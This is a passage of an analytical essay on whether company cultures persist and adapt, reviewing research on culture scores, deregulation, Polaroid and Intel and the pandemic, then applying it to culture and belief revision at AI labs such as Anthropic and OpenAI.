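The Stanford companies were few and young. *Set in Stone*, a 2026 conference paper by Li, Liu and colleagues, followed 6,917 listed companies between 2002 and 2021, for a total of 55,377 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). It measured culture from transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss the company's results with investors and analysts.

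Kai Li had developed the method earlier with other co-authors, and research on the pandemic uses a similar score. The method covers five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. The researchers choose a few seed words for each value, and a computer program builds a dictionary by adding words that tend to appear in similar contexts. A company's score on each value for the year depends on how often words from that dictionary occur in the question-and-answer part of its calls. The total is the sum of the five scores.

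If an analyst asks why a new product is late, a chief executive who replies that the design and factory teams are collaborating on a more creative solution would raise the company's scores for teamwork and innovation. Replying that a supplier missed a delivery would add little or nothing to either score.

Li and her co-authors say companies with high totals have strong cultures, but the total measures how much executives talk about five widely admired values, not how much people agree on norms or how strongly they hold them. A company where everyone fiercely believed in secrecy and speed would have a strong culture by the usual definition and might still score low.

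Differences between companies' culture scores shrink over time, but much of the difference lasts at least a decade. Li and colleagues sorted companies by score into four equal groups each year and followed each group for ten years. The top group's average fell from 23.0 to 20.1, and the bottom group's rose from 8.8 to 12.0. The gap shrank from 14.2 points to 8.1, mostly in the first few years, so about 57% of it remained after ten years. Some of the early convergence may be noise, since one unusually enthusiastic call can put a company in the top group.

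### Separating the company from its chief executive

Li and colleagues estimated fixed effects to see whether culture is tied to a company or to its leader. A firm fixed effect is a number that stays the same for one company in every year of the data. If company A scores 19, 20 and 21 over three years and company B scores 9, 10 and 11, their fixed effects are about 20 and 10, and these two numbers account for nearly all the differences among the six scores. A chief executive fixed effect is a similar number for a person, and it stays the same when that person changes jobs.

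Firm fixed effects accounted for 86% of the variation that the full model explained, and chief executive effects for 13%. The model explained about three-quarters of all variation, so firm effects accounted for about two-thirds of the total. The analysis covered 2,587 companies, a subset of the sample.

The split between company and leader is also less certain than it looks from these percentages. Firm effects alone explain 61% of the variation, and chief executive effects alone explain 60%. The two largely overlap because many companies had only one chief executive during the period and most chief executives led only one company.

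Executives who change companies help to separate a company's effect on culture from its chief executive's. Suppose the chief executive of company A, which scores 20, moves to company B, which scores 10. If B's score rises towards 20 while she is there and falls when she leaves, she should get the credit. If it stays at 10, the culture evidently belongs to the company. Li and colleagues found 117 people who had each spent at least three years as chief executive at two or more companies. Across the 122 companies involved, firm effects accounted for 95% of the explained variation and chief executive effects for 1%.

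This is good evidence that new chief executives rarely bring along their previous company's way of talking. It doesn't prove that leaders don't matter, because the board of a company that talks a lot about teamwork may appoint someone who already does. Li and colleagues found signs of such matching. They also found evidence that immigrant employees were less likely to leave if their home country's typical values resembled the company's. Both results fit Van den Steen's theory that hiring spreads and preserves a founder's beliefs.

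A fixed effect also captures everything else about a company that stays the same. A maker of aircraft parts, for example, will mention quality every year because its customers ask about it. Differences between companies persisted after Li and colleagues adjusted for industry, size, age and other characteristics, so the type of business isn't the whole explanation. The same method attributes 89% of the explained variation in companies' debt (relative to book assets) to firm effects, so culture is not unusual in having a large firm effect.

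### Does the persistence go back to the founding?

Because the data begin in 2002, a fixed effect can't show whether a company acquired its habits at its founding or 30 years later. Li and colleagues therefore looked at 1,236 companies that went public in 2002 or later. A company that scored one standard deviation higher in the year it went public tended to score 0.452 standard deviations higher in later years, so typically less than half of the initial difference lasted. Initial culture still predicted later culture better than size, age, debt or profitability did.

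"Initial" here means at flotation, which typically comes nine years after founding. Many of the Stanford companies had changed their blueprints by then. Li and colleagues repeated the test on companies that floated within ten years of founding and found a somewhat weaker link. They also used employee reviews to compare companies before and after flotation, and found no significant change in culture. These checks make it more likely that the score reflects something older than the flotation, but they don't show that it dates from the founding.

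The paper calculates from one set of estimates that the influence of initial culture would take more than 22,300 years to disappear. That number comes from extending a logarithmic curve far beyond 20 years of data. More useful estimates leave out the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board. In these, the influence did fade, and was about a third weaker after ten years than after one. Early culture therefore seems to outlast its founders, but it lasts better while they are there.

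Li and colleagues also tried to link culture to founders' backgrounds. Founders who began their careers in a recession tended to have companies with lower culture scores, while founders with surnames from countries where people dislike uncertainty had companies with higher scores. The paper also reports that founders from racially diverse counties built stronger cultures, but this looks like a mistake. Its diversity index can't exceed 0.8 with five racial groups, yet the reported average is 0.859. The scale may have been reversed, which would mean that founders from more diverse counties built weaker cultures.

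For AI labs, the bigger limitation is that the score, like most measures of culture, leaves out factual beliefs. A company's score could stay constant for 20 years whether or not its staff changed their minds about the important questions in their industry. The Stanford blueprints are closer to beliefs, since "people stay for challenging work" is a claim that could be wrong. Nearly half the companies changed their blueprints within a few years, but those blueprints were about managing people, not technology or risk.

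### When culture does change

New chief executives usually changed culture scores only slightly and temporarily. Of 2,101 changes of chief executive, 319 brought in an outsider. Scores shifted slightly in the first year after an outsider arrived and returned to their old level from the second year. When the board had removed the previous chief executive for poor performance, the shift was larger and lasted two years before reversing. Successors to founders made no significant difference. Li and colleagues report that culture persisted even when at least half of the top executives left along with the chief executive.

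The results for large acquisitions, accounting frauds and bankruptcies were similar but less certain. Scores fell markedly after bankruptcies, but the drop was not statistically significant, and there may have been too few cases to detect even a large change.

Individual companies can differ from the averages. Dara Khosrowshahi replaced founder Travis Kalanick at Uber and tried to reform its aggressive culture, but admitted after a year that progress was much slower than he had hoped. Satya Nadella, by contrast, is reputed to have made Microsoft more innovative.

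Li and colleagues suggest that a large and lasting change in a company's surroundings could change its culture even when a new leader cannot. They draw on a study of societies by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who used climate records from the years 500 to 1900. Traditions persisted less where the climate had varied more from one generation to the next, presumably because the grandparents' methods were less likely to work for the grandchildren. Company cultures may also persist less when technology keeps changing, but this is an analogy that neither *Set in Stone* nor the Stanford project tested.

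Mass hiring may also change a culture, but neither project isolated its effect. It could matter a great deal at an AI lab. If a company of 100 people doubles in size every year and loses 13% of its original staff each year, it will have 400 employees after two years, and only about 76 of them will be from the original 100. As in March's simulation, though, the newcomers would bring little disagreement if the company chose people who already shared its outlook, which commitment companies try to do.

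## Sudden change: deregulation, digital cameras and the pandemic

A company can keep its early culture for decades without being slow to adapt, because its circumstances may never have required a change. Sørensen had to infer slow learning from the spread of firms' profits. When researchers know when conditions changed, they can observe how long firms keep doing what they did before.

### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

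Until October 1978, a US government board controlled which airlines could enter or leave the market and what they charged. Another agency had similar powers over trucking until 1980. Audia, Locke and Smith (2000), in *The Paradox of Success*, followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms for roughly five years before and five years after deregulation.

Before deregulation, airlines competed mainly by adding flights to existing routes and improving service. Afterwards, they could try new strategies, such as routing passengers through a hub airport or selling cheap tickets with few extras. Trucking firms had to find ways to cut costs as price competition spread.

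Audia and his co-authors measured past success by return on sales (profit as a share of revenue) compared with the industry median. They measured persistence by how little seven of each firm's ratios, such as an airline's marketing costs per mile or a trucking firm's average load, varied in the five years after deregulation. The table shows how many standard deviations the second quality in each row changed when the first was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for size, range of business and any change of chief executive around the time of deregulation.

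| Relationship | Airlines | Trucking firms |
|---|---|---|
| Past success and later persistence | +0.83 | +0.24 |
| Persistence and change in profitability | −0.82 | −0.13 |

More successful firms changed less, and performance declined more at firms that changed less. The −0.13 for trucking was only borderline significant, and the large figures for airlines come from just 25 companies.

Luck could explain part of the decline. Suppose a trucking firm that normally earns 5% on sales earns 8% over five lucky years. Its margin will probably fall back towards 5% whatever strategy it follows. If lucky firms also see no reason to change, persistence will appear to have caused the fall. Audia and colleagues didn't include past success when they estimated the effect of persistence on profitability, so they can't rule this out. In trucking, past success was much more closely related to the later decline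 (a correlation of −0.44) than persistence was (−0.12).

The persistence score would also have missed a strategy overhaul made within months of deregulation. A firm that then stuck to its new strategy would have had steady ratios over the next five years, and would have counted as persistent.

### A simulated phone company

An experiment avoids some of these problems, because the researcher can decide who succeeds. Audia and colleagues had 168 final-year students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds, each representing a year. Players started with 7% of their regional market and aimed for 25%. For eight rounds, the way to grow was to enter new markets, hire sales staff and advertise heavily. Then the regulator opened the region to outside competitors and growth slowed. More sales staff and advertising now brought in few customers, and the best strategies were to cut prices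 and form alliances.

The researchers randomly assigned players to low, moderate or high success and used advice to create the difference. Everyone read the company founder's thoughts on strategy, but players in the moderate and high groups also got detailed suggestions about what would work. After deregulation, the more successful players were more likely to keep expanding their sales staff and advertising. The assigned level of success accounted for about 16% of the variation in persistence. Persistent players lost more profit, but the researchers had written the rules to produce that result.

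Most players knew that the regulator had changed the industry, and those who were more certain of this were no less likely to stick with their existing strategy. Successful players were more satisfied, but they weren't complacent in the usual sense, since they also set themselves higher targets for market share. Players with higher targets persisted more. Successful players seem to have pursued a more ambitious goal with the strategy they already trusted.

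Players could also pay for opinions from executives who had supported the founder or from executives who had questioned his judgement. Successful players consulted the critics less, although they bought about as much information overall. Audia and colleagues advise managers to listen to critics, but the evidence for this advice is weaker than their other evidence. The simple correlation between consulting critics and persistence was only −0.11, which could easily be chance, and a clear effect appeared only after statistical adjustment.

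The experiment can't separate the effect of succeeding from the effect of the advice. Players in the high-success group may have persisted with the old strategy because they had received detailed instructions in it, rather than because it had worked for them. Either explanation is relevant to founding beliefs, since early recruits typically hear the founders' theory and watch it succeed.

Neither study measured the strength of a culture. In the experiment there was no culture, because each student played alone. People can therefore be slow to change course even without social pressure, which makes real cases harder to interpret. Kotter and Heskett listed success among the causes of strong cultures, so when a firm with a strong culture fails to adapt, the cause may be its past success rather than its culture. Audia and colleagues suggest that success might also spread shared beliefs among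 top managers and limit dissent, which would link the two explanations, but they did not test this.

### Polaroid and the belief in film

Polaroid is the best-known case of a shared belief blocking a technology a company already had. Tripsas and Gavetti's *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (2000) studied its response to digital photography in depth. Gavetti later retold the story in *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, from the Tuck School of Business.

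Polaroid, which made instant cameras, firmly believed that technical breakthroughs create their own markets and that the profit in photography comes from film. It therefore sold its cameras at or below cost, much as razor companies sell cheap handles to make money on blades. Both beliefs had a good record. According to *Polaroid*, Davies's lecture notes on the case, sales grew by 23% a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. The company had spent eight and a half years and $500 million developing a single camera, the SX-70.

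Polaroid moved into digital imaging early because it believed in breakthroughs. It set up a digital imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital projects accounted for more than 40% of its research spending. From the mid-1980s the group tried to build a digital camera that would print its own pictures, which would have let Polaroid keep profiting from consumables. The technology wasn't ready, so the group turned to a digital camera without a printer. By 1993 it had a working prototype with a resolution of about a million pixels, arguably the first of its kind for consumers.

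A group at Polaroid believed that digital cameras were the future of photography. Senior managers still believed in film, and a camera that used none didn't fit their idea of how the company made money. They made the group work on a digital X-ray machine instead, which flopped. Polaroid didn't sell a digital camera until 1996, for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1997 more than 90% of its revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost $120–130 million. The company went bankrupt in 2001.

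Polaroid's staff could explore any technology they liked, but they couldn't act on a discovery that contradicted the company's theory of how it made money. Its research budget would still have made it look highly adaptable. Chatman and colleagues used growth in research spending to check their measure of adaptability, and Polaroid might have passed that check.

Polaroid is a weaker example of the harm done by consensus, because its people didn't agree. The digital imaging group rejected the belief in film, said so, and lost the argument to people with more power. In March's terms, some members knew better than the code, but the company had no way of learning from them. It is also unclear how much an earlier launch would have helped, since senior managers may have been right that selling cameras alone could never replace the profits from film.

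### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel faced a similar challenge in the 1980s but changed course. It started in 1968 as a maker of memory chips and had almost the whole market for a few years. According to Burgelman (1991), in *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*, Intel saw itself as ["the DRAM company"] even after other firms caught up. DRAM was the main type of memory chip. By the early 1980s, Japanese firms were making better memory chips more cheaply.

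Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* tells what happened next, quoting at length from the memoir of Andy Grove, one of Intel's first employees and later its chief executive. When managers at Hewlett-Packard, a customer, reported that Japanese chips were of much higher quality, Intel's first reaction was denial. Its staff held two beliefs that Grove thought were as strong as religious dogmas: that Intel had to develop new manufacturing techniques on memory chips before using them elsewhere, and that customers would leave a supplier without a full range of products.

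Business slumped in mid-1984, and Intel's managers argued for a year about how to save the memory business. In mid-1985 Grove asked Gordon Moore, the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board fired them both. Moore replied at once that the new boss would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. The exit took another year. The manager in charge of memory chips couldn't accept the decision and moved to another job. His successor persuaded Grove to keep funding research into chips they both knew Intel would never sell.

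When the sales force told customers, most of them hardly cared, and some remarked that Intel had taken a long time. The belief that customers needed a full product range was false, and Intel could have found this out earlier by asking them.

Intel's norm of fierce argument did not prevent any of this. Grove recalled that an open-minded discussion of leaving the memory business was "simply impossible". A company can evidently encourage dissent and still have a premise that its people can't discuss. Tripsas (2009) offers one explanation in *Technology, Identity, and Inertia*. She argues that members notice and interpret events in ways that fit their organisation's identity, so they may miss an opportunity that challenges that identity. For example, an employee who thinks of Intel as a memory company will see a bad quarter as a reason to make better memory chips.

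A routine that didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about Intel's identity helped the company. Production planners and finance staff met regularly to divide factory capacity among products, and they gave more to the more profitable ones. By the time top managers decided to leave the memory business, only one of Intel's eight chip factories was still making memory chips. The planners had moved the company towards microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, without anyone announcing a new strategy.

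Intel's earnings fell to one cent a share in 1985, and the company lost $173 million in 1986. But Rumelt notes in *Intel's Fall From Grace* that its microprocessor business was profitable and growing, which also made the decision to leave memory chips easier. Polaroid's managers, by contrast, would have had to give up a profitable business for one that was losing money.

It is less clear whether Intel's leaders changed their beliefs because of evidence. Evidence about Japanese quality and prices had been available for years. Grove wrote that senior managers needed a crisis and "the sight of unrelenting red ink" before they acted. He described Intel as a well-managed company with a strong culture, and concluded that it had almost missed the change. He was writing about ten years later, about a decision he had helped make and that had turned out well, so his admission of the delay is more persuasive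 than his account of the rescue.

### What famous failures leave out

Polaroid and Intel are famous because of how their stories ended, so they are an unreliable guide to how often strong beliefs do harm. Few people write case studies about companies that were right to ignore a fashionable technology. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, observes that Kodak has become a standard example of failure for scholars and managers, and that most accounts blame inertia. The press also routinely reports the fall of well-known companies, but O'Reilly and Tushman point out that a sizeable number of firms are more than 200 years old.

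Suppose 100 companies are each warned that a new technology will destroy their business, and the warning is correct for ten of them. If all 100 ignore it, 90 lose nothing and ten fail, and business schools write cases about the ten. A student who reads only those cases will conclude that a company that ignores such warnings always fails, when the true rate is one in ten. Heeding the warnings might still be worthwhile, depending on what a response would cost, but the student can't work that out from the cases.

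Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. In his speech to management scholars, *Keynote Transcript*, Grove (1998) said the hardest part was telling a fundamental change from the many ordinary ones, and that he had never found a satisfactory way to do it. Polaroid's $500 million camera might have become a standard example of stubbornness if customers hadn't wanted it.

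### Strong-culture firms in the pandemic

The pandemic lets researchers compare companies without starting from a list of failures. In *The Role of Corporate Culture in Bad Times*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared the share prices of 2,394 US companies between 2 January and 20 March 2020. They chose that end date because the Federal Reserve and Congress announced large support programmes the following week.

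They scored earnings calls for the same five values as *Set in Stone* and called a culture strong if the company's total for 2017 was in the top quarter. The scores predated the pandemic, so a company couldn't be rated strong merely because it had coped well.

Shares in these companies did about 4.9 percentage points better than those of other companies in the same industries. The gap was 3.9 points after adjusting for differences such as size, debt, cash and earlier profitability.

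Li and colleagues also estimated how hard the pandemic had hit each company. They trained a program to sort the pandemic-related passages of earnings calls into topics, then calculated the total share devoted to six kinds of trouble, including falling demand, disrupted supplies and staff safety. Among companies without a strong culture, monthly returns were about 1.1 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure to these troubles. Among strong-culture companies, the difference was only about 0.1 points.

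Over the rest of 2020, strong-culture companies that the pandemic had hit hard also had higher sales per employee and higher profit margins than comparable companies, but they gained no market share. Companies that scored high on integrity, respect and teamwork were less likely to lay people off as their exposure to the pandemic rose.

The study also reports that strong-culture companies were more likely to adopt digital technology and develop new products. The researchers measured both by how much of the executives' discussion of the pandemic was about them, so the finding is not direct evidence that the companies adapted. A chief executive who liked to talk about innovation in 2017 would probably talk about new products in 2020, whether or not the company launched any.

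The results don't directly test the pessimistic view of strong cultures, though they seem to contradict it. The score gives credit for innovation, so it partly measures the content of a company's values, and it doesn't measure how far employees agree. Sørensen measured how much a firm's results varied, while this study measured whether its shares fell less than other companies'. Share prices over eleven weeks also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from how well a company adapted.

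### Short shocks and lasting shifts

Even with a better measure of culture, the first months of the pandemic would have been a different kind of test from deregulation or digital photography. When Nike closed its shops in March 2020, it ran a digital marketing campaign and kept selling online. Its staff had to reorganise their work within days, but they could keep their beliefs about why people buy sports shoes.

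A strong culture should help with this kind of problem. Li and colleagues rely on the economist David Kreps's argument that culture is useful in unforeseen situations that contracts don't cover, because people who share norms can work out what to do without negotiating.

Researchers call change "discontinuous" when it challenges a firm's assumptions about how it creates value and earns money from it. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* gives digital photography and online bookselling as examples. Agreement may hurt a firm in these cases, because people who coordinate well on a false assumption will carry out the wrong plan efficiently. Sørensen's theory allows for both outcomes, and Posen and Levinthal's simulations suggest that failing to explore does more harm when a change lasts.

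How long a change lasts may matter less than whether it makes a shared belief false. A bank whose managers are sure that depositors will never all withdraw at once can fail in a weekend. A permanent rise in fuel tax, on the other hand, may not disprove anything an airline's managers believe about their customers.

How soon leaders can see that they are wrong also matters. Everyone at Nike knew on the same day that the shops had closed. Intel's losses became impossible to ignore within about a year of the slump. At Polaroid, film still brought in most of the revenue four years after the digital prototype, so the managers who had blocked the prototype seemed to be right.

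Grove described this difficulty in his 1998 speech. Intel had a rule that people should argue with data, not emotions, but he had come to think that data describe a company's past and that a fundamental change starts out too small to show up in them. Intel's managers had recently dismissed cheap personal computers for this reason. The cheapest category had once been only 3–5% of US retail desktop sales, and its growth to about 20% looked like part of an old cycle. Grove's remedy was to listen to junior staff who brought bad news and make sure they weren't afraid to, since senior managers are usually among the last to notice such a change.

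To test the distinction properly, researchers would measure how much employees agreed with one another before a change with a known date, then compare firms whose core beliefs the change made false with firms it only disrupted. Employee reviews from before 2020 would make this possible for the pandemic, which permanently changed some businesses, such as those that depended on office workers coming in every day.

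AI labs face both kinds of change. A security breach would require staff to cooperate quickly, and a lab with a strong culture might handle it very well. Evidence that a founding belief about AI is wrong might build up slowly while the lab's products kept selling. Outsiders who saw the lab respond well to a breach would learn little about how it would treat that evidence.

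## Accounts of culture inside AI labs

Most public accounts of culture inside AI labs come from chief executives, former employees and journalists' anonymous sources. These people can describe what leaders try to instil and how colleagues react to one another. But researchers can't calculate a lab's consensus score from these accounts. They would need to ask a good sample of its staff the same questions, and to compare labs they would need to do this at several.

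### Anthropic by the research's measures

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. Most early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members had come to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. Van den Steen's model predicts this pattern, since people who share a founder's beliefs are more eager to join.

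Kotter and Heskett's raters gave high marks to firms that made their values clear and pressed managers to follow them, and Anthropic would surely score well on this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on culture. Every two weeks he talks to staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on anything from product strategy to geopolitics (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). He also posts on Slack, where employees often write replies as long as his posts, according to the business site Founded.

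The raters also looked for managers who talk about their company's "style". Anthropic's staff call themselves Ants and the fortnightly talks "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The remaining indicator, keeping to long-standing policies, does not fit a five-year-old company well. But Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, says the company has had a culture interview "since day one", and the Post found that even applicants for back-office jobs had to take it. An engineer told the technology news site The Information that recruiters also ask the friends and former colleagues of many candidates about the candidates' character.

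Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that interviewers asked one applicant how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Two former employees said this question was added later, though candidates were already reporting it in 2025.

Hiring people who accept that possibility should help a lab update, because they would resist less if the evidence showed it was time to stop. But candidates can easily give the right answer without meaning it, and interviewers would struggle to tell. One candidate wrote on Blind, the anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Later candidates who read that post have a motive to act like believers, as Li and Van den Steen's doubters do. The financial stakes have also risen. When Anthropic floated in November 2026, the average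 employee's shares were worth more than $40 million, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026).

Amodei seems to have doubts about how well the screening works. In February 2026 he said the company had done extremely well at giving everyone faith in their colleagues' motives. By August, a source had told Axios that he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. He made the first statement in public, as chief executive of a company that needed recruits and investors, so the source's account is probably the better guide.

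#### Shared beliefs and social pressure

The Post's reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic. Besides values, they describe beliefs that people inside the company treat as obvious: that AI is bound to overtake people, that America has to hold back China's progress in the field, and that Claude may have some form of consciousness. The first is a forecast, and the second depends on forecasts. This is rare evidence of consensus about factual beliefs. But a dozen or so people can't represent a company of more than 5,000, and those who talk to reporters may have unusually strong feelings about it.

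The memoir *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) gives a better view of norm intensity. Ivan Vendrov joined in a junior role in late 2022, when about 40 people worked in the office. He recalls that the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, and that the next day a co-founder posted on Slack that the meal had set the wrong tone and he would have preferred rice and beans. The post resembles the rebuke at Nordstrom, except that it came from someone with authority.

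Vendrov also remembers a lunch where someone said that everyone was at the lab because they worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. A teammate replied that some people just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Nobody told the teammate off, but a new recruit at that table would have learned which answer was normal. Vendrov was writing from memory more than three years later, and he warns that he remembers the emotional moments best.

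Staff retention is weaker evidence of a strong culture than it may appear. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. SignalFire, the venture capital firm that produced the figure, advises start-ups to copy Anthropic's careful interviewing for cultural fit (*What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*). But 80% retention over two years means about 11% left each year, not far below the 13% average at the Silicon Valley companies in the Stanford project. People also have a reason to stay at any company whose shares are rising fast, whatever they think of its norms.

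### Dissent at Anthropic

Vendrov found the leaders "very responsive to criticism" but still kept quiet. He thought that Anthropic's overall approach to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, didn't add up. His colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win any of the arguments, so he "swallowed" his doubts and resolved to find better evidence. That may have been the right response, since he could have been wrong. But it also shows how a company that welcomes argument can lose a dissenting view, even a sound one, if the person who holds it argues less well than their colleagues and gives up.

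Others have dissented in public. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). According to The State of AI, a small news site, Hubinger, who then led alignment science at Anthropic, had spoken about extinction under his own name.

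Such an estimate doesn't contradict the company's beliefs. In a 2022 memo quoted by the Post, Amodei put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. Coxon disagreed with the company about how to respond to the danger. He thought it was reckless to keep developing such systems, whereas Anthropic was founded on the idea that a careful company should build them. Staff can evidently be very blunt about the risk and keep their jobs. It is harder to tell how freely they can dispute the strategy, because the best-known person to do so had already resigned. In March's simulation, an organisation that loses such people can no longer correct the code.

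Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision. Former employees may be nostalgic for a smaller company or feel that it let them down, while the spokesperson's job is to defend it. But the former employees' account fits Amodei's reported worry about newcomers, which he has no obvious reason to invent.

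Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of another report by The Information, quotes an investor who thought Amodei was less like a chief executive than a religious leader. Other investors said that he ignored even experienced technology executives. When a director proposed a publicity campaign about the benefits of AI, Amodei refused immediately. These investors stand to gain if the public likes Anthropic more, and a chief executive who rejects their advice on publicity may still accept evidence about AI.

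The complaint still matters because one person, Amodei, conveys so much of the culture. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus lists his reputation among the risks to investors. If staff take their picture of the world largely from his talks and essays, the company may be slow to revise a belief until he does, and then change quickly.

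### OpenAI: a shared habit of acting fast

Calvin French-Owen, a former start-up founder, wrote the most detailed first-hand account of OpenAI, where he worked as an engineer from May 2024 until mid-2025. *Reflections on OpenAI*, published on his website calv.info, describes something close to the adaptability norm that Chatman and colleagues measured in technology companies. The table compares his observations with statements from their sorting task.

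| Statement | Counts towards adaptability? | French-Owen's account |
|---|---|---|
| Being willing to experiment | Yes | Three or four prototypes of Codex, a coding tool, existed before the company decided to launch one |
| Being quick to take advantage of opportunities | Yes | A team of about 17 built and launched Codex in seven weeks |
| Predictability | No | When he asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one |
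| Being rule oriented | No | Small groups started projects without asking permission |
| Making your numbers | No | Staff measured everything by subscriptions to the "pro" plan |
| Being careful | No | Many people worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons |

The first four rows suggest a high score for adaptability. The last two would lower it, by an amount that depends on how staff ranked them against speed and experimentation.

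Consensus looks lower. French-Owen wrote that there was "no single OpenAI experience", and that people's goals and viewpoints depended on their team and how long they had been there. The longest-serving employees were more likely to see OpenAI as a research lab or a non-profit working for the public good. Chatman and colleagues suspected that adaptable companies with low consensus coordinate badly. French-Owen saw some signs of this, including half a dozen pieces of software for the same job, but poor coordination doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from launching products.

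French-Owen also wrote that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime" when it gets new information. His examples are about products and staffing. IBM was similarly quick to build a personal computer, but it kept its old assumption about what business it was in. French-Owen mentions building artificial general intelligence (AGI) as OpenAI's goal and doesn't describe anyone questioning it.

He had some reason to describe OpenAI favourably, since he left on good terms, thanked dozens of colleagues by name and thought the work might draw him back. But he also criticised the company for publishing too little of its safety research. His account is now well over a year old, and he noted that OpenAI was already hiring more senior leaders from outside.

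### Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines

There is much less evidence about Google DeepMind, and it concerns who has left. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reports that the loss of senior researchers had led some people to doubt whether the lab could stay at the forefront. One of those researchers, the Nobel laureate John Jumper, went to Anthropic. A newsletter article, The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026), reports that a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic.

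None of this shows what DeepMind's norms are, because people can change jobs for money, computing power or a more interesting project. French-Owen did say that Google, unlike OpenAI, clearly doesn't change course quickly when new information arrives. Kotter and Heskett collected this kind of judgement from rivals too, but they averaged several people's ratings, whereas this is one person's opinion, and it is about Google as a whole rather than DeepMind specifically.

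Thinking Machines Lab, a younger company, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. One of them, Lilian Weng, resigned in July 2026, citing exhaustion. Two days later there were reports that she was joining OpenAI to lead research on AI systems that improve themselves. *Set in Stone* found that early culture lasts better while founders are present, and after these departures the company can't rely on its founders to maintain its early culture. The departures don't show what the founders believed or whether they disagreed.

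### How labs differ from the firms in the research

Anthropic is about as old as the Stanford companies were when researchers first visited, and its founders still run it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as letting them largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of share. This should make the company slower to revise its founding beliefs, because an outside successor is less likely and, if the Stanford results are a guide, staff react worst to changes made by a founder. But founders with that much power can also act quickly once they change their minds.

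Rodan's simulations suggest that rapid hiring should help a lab keep learning, provided the newcomers see the world differently. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees in early 2026 and 5,300 by the end of November, so more than half of its November staff had joined since then. At OpenAI, staff numbers tripled in a year, and French-Owen had been there longer than 70% of his colleagues when he left. But Anthropic's interviews are meant to limit differences in values, and probably limit differences in belief as well. Recruits who come for the money may be less attached to the founding beliefs, but they also have a reason not to question a strategy that is making them rich.

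AI labs probably swap staff with direct rivals more often than most of the firms in the research did. A researcher who arrives from a competitor knows what it tried and what failed, which should speed up learning. Amodei deliberately uses hiring to influence rivals. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says that a rival tends to adopt a practice after hearing about it around five times. In the remarks Fore quotes, he doesn't name a company that did so.

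Being able to move easily between labs also lets people sort themselves by belief. Anthropic exists because a group who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders could leave and raise money. The industry gained a lab with a different outlook, but OpenAI lost the people most likely to challenge its views. Mobility may therefore make the industry more adaptable but each lab more uniform.

Finally, Sørensen's measure of reliability would work badly here. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but recorded a loss of about $80 billion, because the rising value of its shares forced it to revalue some of its debt. That would count as a wild swing in performance under Sørensen's method, although the business was doing well. Profits are also a poor warning signal for a lab with plenty of cash. Intel's managers gave up memory chips only after they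 saw heavy losses. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, so it could hold a mistaken belief for a long time before running short of money.

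## How AI labs have revised their early beliefs about technology and strategy

Several AI labs stated their early beliefs publicly and later changed them, so anyone can compare the two versions. It is harder to tell why a lab changed. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released an open language model, its last for many years, and took on investors who expected a return. Its leaders may have learned something about the technology, or they may have found a good reason to do what was profitable.

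### What would count as updating

To judge whether a lab has revised a belief, an outsider needs a dated statement of the original, because leaders who describe their old views from memory may make them sound better than they were. The outsider then looks for evidence against the belief, followed by a change in what the lab says or does. A lab that changed later than its rivals was probably slow, since they could see much of the same evidence. If the change also brought in money, customers or political goodwill, it is weak evidence that the lab learned anything.

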